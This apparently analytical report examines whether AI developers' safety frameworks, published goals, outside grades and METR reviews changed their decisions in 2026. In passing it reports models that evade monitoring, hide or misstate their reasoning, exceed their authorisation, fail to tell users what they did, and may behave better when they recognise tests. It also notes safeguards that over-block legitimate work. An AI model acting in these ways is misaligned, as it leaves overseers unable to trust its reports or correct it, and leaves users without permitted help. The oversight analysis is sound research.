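OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra followed its published rules more closely. In early August, OpenAI said it was slowing the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of such concerns. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached that level and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first. The release began two days later.

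Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, so it could be harder to know what it was thinking or doing, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). OpenAI released the model with this known weakness, for which there was apparently no threshold, whereas the finding about cyberattacks had a threshold and led to restricted access. We can't tell from one case whether the threshold made the difference, since executives may also have considered cyberattacks the more urgent danger.

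The threshold itself was open to revision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, while it was still deciding what to do with Astra. There were good reasons to revise it, since much of the document dated from 2023 and described dangers that were then theoretical. But a company that revises a rule while it applies to its most valuable product can make the rule easier to meet. The company could prevent this by promising to apply the old version to any model already under assessment.

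The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace to a rule. The model's failures to stay within its authorisation and to tell users what it had done were of the same kinds that had caused trouble in the summer. The finding came before any known harm from this model, but executives who had just dealt with the Hugging Face incident were easier to persuade than they would have been a year earlier. They also already had Astra to sell, so they gave up less by holding back its successor.

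### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic sums up its overall judgement of a risk in a few words, such as "very low". The following table shows its 2026 ratings of the risk from misaligned models and what the company did at about the same time. The February rating covers only sabotage by the model.

| Date | Model or scope | Rating | Actions at about the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Three days of the next model's training undone |
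| April | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Freeze on training tasks; engineers moved to security |
| June | Mythos 5 | Very low | General release of a version with safeguards |
| August | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Pauses after the July incidents |

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on the 14th. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is about the report's security findings, notes that two of the four risks the report covers, misalignment and help with known chemical and biological weapons, had risen, but that neither was above "low". Anthropic retrospectively raised its February rating for the weapons risk because of the gap in the contractors' classifiers.

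There is little evidence that the new misalignment rating itself led to any action. Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. It did pause some training that summer, but attributed those pauses to the incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change of rating to security incidents too. Most likely, the same events caused both the pauses and the new rating, and the pauses would probably have happened even if the rating had stayed at "very low".

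Anthropic's policy required nothing more. Its triggers depend on what models can do, so a change in the risk rating doesn't oblige anyone to act. The ratings also have no fixed meaning. A move from "very low" to "low" could reflect a tenfold rise in risk, from 0.1% to 1%, or a minor one, from 0.9% to 1.1%. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had described alignment risk as "low" while a later section described it as "very low". If a "low" rating had required a meeting or a delay, someone would probably have caught the mistake before publication.

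The April document may have had more influence than its rating suggests. It warned that Anthropic would have to speed up its work on protections to keep risks low, and it admitted specific errors. That same month, Anthropic was freezing its training tasks and moving engineers to security. The document can't have caused decisions that managers were already making, but it shows that a developer can make detailed admissions and large changes while its headline rating barely moves.

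A rating can also stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker. In August, Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure further progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already found the February conclusion on this danger inadequately supported. A reader who followed only the one-word ratings would have had no warning before Anthropic declared in November that it had met its threshold for automated research.

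The August report also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models that it never intends to release. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He thinks Anthropic may have had several good reasons to keep it private, including the danger of releasing it. But staff were using Model 2 heavily for programming and generating data. A decision not to release a model is therefore weak evidence that a company considers it too dangerous, and such a decision does not reduce the risks of using the model internally.

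### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. They said some models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

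Several employees also thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Executives had heard of problems, however. In August, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment work wrote publicly that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about how severe the problems are and what should be done about them than about whether executives have heard of them.

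OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that an unreleased model can still be dangerous, and that Anthropic might delay its work even if this proved expensive. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow more security work. Employees were asking for concrete decisions like this one, although Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted or what finding led to it.

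Neither company addressed whether executives had overruled a particular warning. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report includes no response from executives to the claim about profits. The anonymous sources described a general fear rather than a specific finding, its date and the decision that followed. They were also two dozen people willing to talk to a reporter, so their views don't show how many of their colleagues agree. Their account is good evidence of a serious dispute inside both companies, but it doesn't belong in the table as a case of managers ignoring a report.

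### Which cases become public

In almost every case in the table, the developer did something about the problem. This is partly because developers decide which cases to publish. A company that delays a model for safety reasons can reassure regulators and customers by publicizing the delay. If managers read a warning and release the model anyway, and nothing visibly goes wrong, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it.

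Two hypothetical developers each make 40 serious internal findings in a year. Each publicises 60% of the findings it acts on and 5% of those it does not act on.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings acted on | 30 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Public cases of action | 18 | 6 |
| Public cases of inaction (average) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| True share acted on | 75% | 25% |
| Share acted on in public cases | 97% | 80% |

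Developer B does not act on three-quarters of its findings, but in public it appears to act on most of them. The number of public cases distinguishes the two developers better than the share of findings they appear to act on, but only because both made the same number of findings and were equally willing to discuss them. Outsiders don't know how many findings a real company has made or how willing it is to discuss them.

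Financial incentives strengthen developers' tendency to publish only the cases that reflect well on them. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that business was sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. Publishing an account of a careful delay helps with both aims, while disclosing that executives considered and rejected a warning helps with neither, even if they had good reasons.

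Developers sometimes publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifiers, the repeated training error and the flags that its reviewers wrongly dismissed. Redwood's critic wanted to encourage it to keep doing so. OpenAI admitted that testers had been uneasy about GPT-4o, but by then millions of users had seen the problem. Anthropic's admissions are better evidence of candour because outsiders would probably not have discovered those faults.

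People who leave can fill some of the gaps. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Because he named no finding, date or decision, outsiders can't tell whether he meant an ignored safety report or the ordinary compromises of working at a company.

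A count of all findings, including those that managers dismissed, would be more informative than any number of individual stories. Anthropic came closest to providing one when it disclosed that it had flagged more than 10% of its training tasks during the April freeze. It did not disclose how many flags its reviewers had wrongly dismissed before then, or how long the faulty tasks had stayed in training as a result.

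## Do published safety goals and self-graded progress bind a developer?

A developer that publishes a goal before it knows the outcome has less control over which results the public hears about. If it announces twelve goals and later mentions only eight, readers can ask about the other four. Anthropic introduced a list of this kind, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), in February 2026 with Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

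### How the Roadmap works

The goals cover security, protection against misuse, alignment and public policy. Each has a target date, and some have a stated level of confidence, such as "moderate" or "high". Anthropic records changes in dated notes. When it completes or substantially changes a goal, it moves the goal to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), which keeps the original wording.

The public version leaves out details that might help attackers or competitors. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full text, so employees can check claims of success that outsiders can't.

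Anthropic reserves the right to change its safety goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making one less ambitious simply because the company can't achieve it. It has set no penalty for missing a goal, and no release depends on meeting one.

### What happened to the goals

By late November 2026 Anthropic had published twelve dated goals, counting the launch of its "moonshot" security research and the two resulting projects separately. Seven were closed:

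| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three moonshot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Had started two by 2 April | Met, perhaps a day late |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March | Met |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Considered it met as of 8 July | Met, perhaps a week late |
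| Plan a research environment under extreme security | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" | Mostly met, after a 138-day extension |
| Build a prototype that ties outputs to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Prototype works on real traffic | Met |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October | Partly met, then dropped |
| Automate red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 | Met early, by Anthropic's own test |

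Of the five open goals, the first falls due on 15 December 2026 and the last on 1 July 2027.

Anthropic has not labelled any goal as missed. That alone isn't reassuring, because World Bank staff also reported very few failures in work that nobody validated. But the archive contains a clear shortfall in the goal on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave. Anthropic had promised to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly, probably by training deliberately misaligned models and checking whether its assessments caught them. It did some of this, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

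Under the same goal, Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It no longer does this routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The check may have been redundant, or it may have been bad at finding conflicts. Anthropic could find out which by planting known conflicts in the data and counting how many the check catches.

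### One goal from start to finish

*Red-teaming* means attacking your own protections to find their weaknesses. Anthropic also runs a *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders who find ways past its classifiers. On 19 February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal red-teaming method for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method was to be at least as good at finding ways past them as all the bounty participants combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. To judge the result, it would write a report on whether its own findings, taken together, were more substantial than the bounty's.

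Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September on its biological weapons classifiers. Across 24 pairs of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had lasted weeks or months.

The wording of the goal doesn't seem to have changed. The archive shows a single version, and the opening description matches Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) as it stood in June. But the comparison was narrower than the goal, because it covered biological but not chemical weapons and measured the system against the best submission for each pair instead of everything the participants found. If ten people each find a different weakness and the system finds one that is worse than any of theirs, the system wins the comparison,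 but Anthropic learns of one weakness to fix instead of ten.

The 24 results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they reuse the same eight questions. A system that could match or beat people on 90% of such questions would have only an 8% chance of a perfect record in 24 independent trials, but a 43% chance in eight. The perfect record therefore doesn't rule out a system that would do worse than people on one in ten such questions.

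Anthropic judged the result itself and plans to publish a fuller account. Independent experts could test the claim that the system outperformed all the participants combined by rating both sets of findings without knowing which came from the system. Until then, it is reasonable to believe the system is very good at finding weaknesses in the biological classifiers, and to treat the comparison with the participants as Anthropic's opinion.

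### Did the goals change what people worked on?

Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function". Many of the goals require different departments to cooperate, and a public date gives each department a reason to put the shared work ahead of its own. As a precedent, Anthropic cites its stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it first applied to Claude Opus 4.

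However, those protections were part of a gate, so finishing them late would have delayed the company's most important product. Finishing a Roadmap goal late has no such effect, so the precedent is better evidence that gates bind a developer than that voluntary goals do.

The target dates may still have had some effect. Anthropic finished the data retention report three days early, and declared the moonshot launch and the policy proposals complete within about a week of their target dates. Deadlines often make people hurry, which could explain this timing, but staff may also have chosen dates that fitted work they were already planning. The target date is unlikely to explain why the red-teaming system was ready 87 days early.

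In May, Anthropic postponed its plan for a highly secure research environment so that staff could work on a broad set of security improvements due in July 2027, even though the postponed goal had the earlier date. The security team's warning in April probably influenced this decision more than either date did. If so, Anthropic departed from the Roadmap's schedule because it had better information, as a sensible manager would want.

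Keeping the postponed goal on the list may have helped it survive. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run some models in isolation in the near future. Isolating those models is easier than isolating all research, so Anthropic may not have changed its mind completely.

The Roadmap had less influence on the timing of AI development. Anthropic thought its models could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have achieved most of the Roadmap's goals by then. In November, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. At that point, two of the goals, automated investigation of attacks and central monitoring of its development work, were still unfinished, and it had retired a third,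 on Claude's constitution. The Roadmap did not require Anthropic to wait for any of these goals.

### Choosing and rewriting the goals

Some goals were easy to meet. For two of the seven closed goals, Anthropic only had to start a project or write an internal report, and it had said it was highly confident of doing both. It will meet one of the new goals if, by 15 January 2027, it either publishes a proposal on how governments could influence the pace of AI development or explains why it decided not to.

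Other goals are ambitious but hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. It has good reason not to show attackers which improvements are missing, but it could let an independent reviewer count them.

Anthropic has also understated the importance of some changes to its goals in its notes. It originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it "clarified" that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If staff revised the constitution on 1 March and Anthropic deployed such a model on 1 June, the deadline could be 30 May under the first wording but would be 30 August under the second. The new rule is sensible if the public mainly needs to know what current models are trained on, but it also lets Anthropic keep a revision private for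 longer.

Some corrections give little reason for suspicion. In July, Anthropic changed a September date on the page from the 15th to the 30th and said the 15th was a typing error. Its note from May had already given the 30th, which supports that explanation.

A developer can also change its policy without updating the related goal. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August Risk Report, Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not reach the new threshold. The Roadmap still uses the old wording. In it, Anthropic says it will extend its strict protections to more uses if it determines that models could significantly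 help such groups. A reader of the Roadmap could reasonably ask whether that condition has been met, but the revised policy does not require Anthropic to answer.

### Earlier promises

Anthropic's Roadmap replaced stronger commitments, most importantly the 2023 promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, with weaker ones. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but this didn't restore the duty to do so. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". In reply, Dario Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay of Mythos. thezvi agrees that they were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. Such decisions show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but not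 that a promise made it do so, because it could also have decided the other way.

Developers dropped some promises with less publicity. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not fully done this when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had made the promise outdated and that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Anthropic had not published the detailed warning tests it had also promised. Its main list of policy versions didn't mention the change to the ASL-4 promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the page did.

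Eight days before that release, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's list of revisions to the policy, describes this as a minor change to a footnote. The standard had already excluded threats from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Like OpenAI during its assessment of Astra, Anthropic changed a rule just before applying it to an important new model.

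In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- Tests in one area were not designed to provide the promised safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in scale.

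Few companies volunteer such a list of failures, and Anthropic thought the risk from each one was minimal. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking the gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy, for example by extending the maximum time between tests from three months to six. Each change was defensible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But if a company usually responds to a missed requirement by relaxing or rewording it, it will have fewer failures to report next time without having improved its work.

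In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning much more capable AI. The figure makes the pledge easier to check, but only if someone publishes how much computing power the work receives. OpenAI disbanded the team leading this work in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing 20%.

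The Roadmap improves on these earlier pledges in one respect, because readers can compare the old and new wording without searching through marked-up policies. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) is less useful for this purpose. It describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, but it is arranged by topic instead of by commitment, so readers must work out for themselves which promises Anthropic has kept.

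### The Public Benefit Report

Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to assess its own success. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own evaluation, according to Cooley GO's *PBC reporting*. The law doesn't require public reports or an outside standard, though the company's charter or bylaws may, according to Justia's *2023 Delaware Code* (2023). Anthropic does more than it must by publishing its report and promising a new one every year.

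Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five aims, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword, Daniela Amodei acknowledges that readers shouldn't take the company's progress on faith. She then cites many figures for its successes, saying that Claude helped security staff find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software and cut the time the World Health Organization's Africa office needs for an Ebola situation report from up to a day to under an hour.

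The account of safety also includes some limitations. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, calls its openness "sobering". She quotes an admission that safeguards against attackers can also block legitimate security and biology work, and that users who apply for an exemption may wait days or weeks. This is useful, but the passage doesn't say how many people are affected, and excessive caution is one of the less embarrassing faults a safety-minded company can admit. A statement as precise as the one about software flaws would give the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block.

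The successes in these passages are also easier to verify than progress towards solving AI safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote more bluntly about that progress in September, saying the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This is one employee's view, but it addresses the first aim more directly than a list of achievements could.

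### Scoring stated confidence

Anthropic stated how confident it was of meeting four of the seven closed goals. If "high" and "moderate" stood for numbers, readers could use these statements to check its judgement. Suppose "high" means 90% and "moderate" means 65%. The *Brier score*, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

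A success forecast at 90% adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, while a failure adds 0.9², or 0.81. At 65%, the figures are about 0.12 and 0.42. Anthropic gave separate levels of confidence for parts of the constitution goal, so there are six forecasts to score:

| Forecast | Confidence | Generous grading | Strict grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start security projects | High | Met: 0.01 | Met: 0.01 |
| Write the data retention report | High | Met: 0.01 | Met: 0.01 |
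| Automate red-teaming | Moderate | Met: 0.12 | Met: 0.12 |
| Update the constitution and check training data | Moderate | Met: 0.12 | Not met: 0.42 |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Moderate | Met: 0.12 | Met: 0.12 |
| Complete the rest of the alignment assessments | High | Met: 0.01 | Not met: 0.81 |
| **Average** | | **0.07** | **0.25** |

A generous grader accepts whatever Anthropic did under each heading. A strict grader fails the training-data check because Anthropic stopped it, and fails the remaining assessments because their testing was less thorough than promised. Anthropic's forecasts look excellent under the generous grading and no better than chance under the strict grading.

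A fair grader might accept the decision to stop a check that found nothing new, but not the testing that Anthropic admitted was incomplete. The score would then be 0.20. Six forecasts are far too few to settle whether Anthropic is overconfident, but they show how much the score depends on who decides what counts as success.

Scoring would also give staff a reason to state their real confidence. If a team believes it has a 65% chance of meeting a goal and says so, its expected score is about 0.23. If it claims 90% to please its managers, its expected score rises to 0.29, which is worse. Counting the goals a team meets gives it no such reason.

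A team could still get a good score by choosing goals it was certain to meet. To discourage this, Anthropic could have an outsider rate each goal's expected safety benefit before work on it begins, and decide at the end whether the company met it.

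## Do outside grades and independent reviews change what developers do?

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its safety goals, so outsiders who doubt its judgment need some way to check it. They can grade a developer on what it publishes, or review its internal evidence if it gives them access. A rule can also entitle them to information the developer would prefer to withhold, which they can use to press for changes.

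### Grades based on public information

The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, grades leading developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers 37 indicators in six areas and uses American school grades. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies on public data and on information the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

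| Company | Score (A+ = 4.3) | July 2026 | Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

A C+ is worth 2.3 on this scale, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, so its lower grade may reflect a very small change. OpenAI moved into the lead in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

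The four companies that did not answer the institute's survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also had the four lowest scores. They may have worse practices, or the graders may have known less about their good ones. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. A company can therefore raise its grade by publishing a policy it has followed for years, which helps outsiders but doesn't make its models safer.

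Other researchers have graded companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best company on each criterion would score 52%.

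The combined score can be much higher than any company's own score because companies are good at different things. Suppose one company scores 60% on testing and nothing on governance, and another does the reverse. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the better half of each would score 60%. A developer with the median framework could almost triple its score by copying its competitors, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why scores are so low. These scores describe what companies have written down, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

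### Do companies improve after a bad grade?

Of the eight companies the institute graded both times, only Meta improved its overall grade. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The index evidently didn't prevent this, but the companies might have retreated further without it.

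A company that does what graders want may have done it for another reason. The institute's summer 2025 edition noted that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after news reports about restrictive terms it had imposed on departing employees, and those reports explain the decision better than a grade does. A company that published its policy later might have been responding to the index, to campaigners, or to a California law that has protected whistleblowers at large AI developers since January 2026. To tell which, one would need to know when the company decided to publish and what its managers were discussing at the time.

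There is clearer evidence that graders can obtain information. In 2024, developers were asked to report on 100 indicators for Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. On average, they disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that transparency then declined in 2025, but the transparency index's criteria were revised and companies were added between the two years, so the scores are not fully comparable.

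The best evidence that ratings can change what companies do comes from environmental ratings. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred companies rated by KLD, an agency that advised socially minded investors. They measured the companies' toxic emissions, which US companies must report to the government.

Chatterji and Toffel used KLD's decision to rate many more companies to study how poor ratings affect emissions. The newly rated companies had not asked for this, so they were unlikely to have timed it to coincide with their own plans to clean up. The researchers compared later changes in emissions at companies that received poor ratings with changes at other companies. If the poorly rated companies cut emissions by 20% and the others by 12%, for example, this method would attribute 8 percentage points to the poor rating. Simply comparing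 emissions before and after a bad rating would be misleading, because a company that gets one after an unusually dirty year will probably do better the next year anyway, and emissions may be falling throughout the economy.

Companies with poor ratings improved more than the others, especially when improvements were cheap or the company had more to gain from them. The comparison can't rule out every other explanation, since heavy polluters may have had more room to improve, but it is much stronger evidence than the timing of one company's announcement.

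AI developers that are about to sell shares to the public may also care about ratings that investors read. If they respond as the polluters did, they will make the cheap improvements first. A grade is therefore more likely to lead to better documents, such as a published whistleblowing policy, than to a postponed release, because delaying a profitable model for a month could cost a great deal.

### What METR saw and disputed

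Reviewers with inside access can examine evidence that graders never see. METR began with a pilot review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models. For this review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the model's alignment, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous autonomy (METR, 2025).

METR had similar access for its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, published in March 2026, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one, but that publishing the rest would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much about the risk.

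METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it disputed much of Anthropic's argument. It was concerned that the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. It also thought Anthropic relied too heavily on a small staff survey to show what the model could not do. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

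The reviewers said they would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence before a release, so METR's agreement in March is weaker support for the February decision to release the model than it first appears.

Private answers from Anthropic led METR to drop or soften several objections. For example, Anthropic's automated scan for training tasks that rewarded power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. METR worried less about this after learning that people had done a basic check of those tasks. Anthropic also revealed that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed errors.

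### A survey of sixteen employees

METR was more critical of Anthropic's February assessment of automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

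Anthropic contacted only the five people who gave worrying answers, so the follow-up could make the result more reassuring but not less, even if some of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question. METR had only summaries of these conversations and saw no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no".

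The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would tick the same box as someone who put it at 1%. Sixteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low.

METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make in response.

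| METR's objection | Expected change to the report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Disclose it |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements, but the report omitted that word | Add the word |
| The lowest possible answer was "less than 50%" | None |
| Anthropic questioned again only those who gave worrying answers | None |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | None |

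The expected changes would make the report more accurate but wouldn't improve its evidence. Anthropic had already finished the survey and couldn't fix it, so METR recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". Judging METR's influence fairly would require checking the next survey as well as the corrected report.

The review also came too late to influence the model's release. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic its list of objections on 25 March and published on 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. METR wanted to replace the veto with a right to redact. A company with a veto may suppress unfavorable reviews, so readers need to know how many reviews went unpublished.

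### The review that preceded a threshold declaration

METR had much more evidence when it studied how quickly Anthropic's research was accelerating. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure.

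In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as weak evidence, as it had treated employees' opinions in the spring, because people had put little effort into them and because making one employee faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who finishes in an hour may still have to wait a day for the experiment to run.

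On 5 November, METR published this study together with a review of the research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, which includes values below and above a doubling, so it can't show on its own whether Anthropic crossed that threshold.

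Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. This is the most promising case of an outside review changing a developer's official position, but the timing doesn't prove that the review caused the change. On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood under its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Anthropic had all the data METR used and may have been about to reach the same conclusion anyway. METR's review would at least have made it awkward for Anthropic to claim that the threshold was still far away.

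Other researchers can't check METR's work properly because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers relying most on METR's judgement about the most important evidence. METR admitted that the public had to trust it more than would be ideal.

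### Evaluators inside the company

In mid-October, Anthropic announced more permanent arrangements for outside evaluators. McCandlish described METR's study of acceleration as separate from this programme. The table follows the three levels of access described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Level | What evaluators can see | Can they publish freely? | Evaluator |
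|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information for a narrow investigation | No, Anthropic must approve publication | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Yes, apart from redactions they can publicly dispute | None named |
| 3 | About as much as an employee | Much the same as level 2 | METR |

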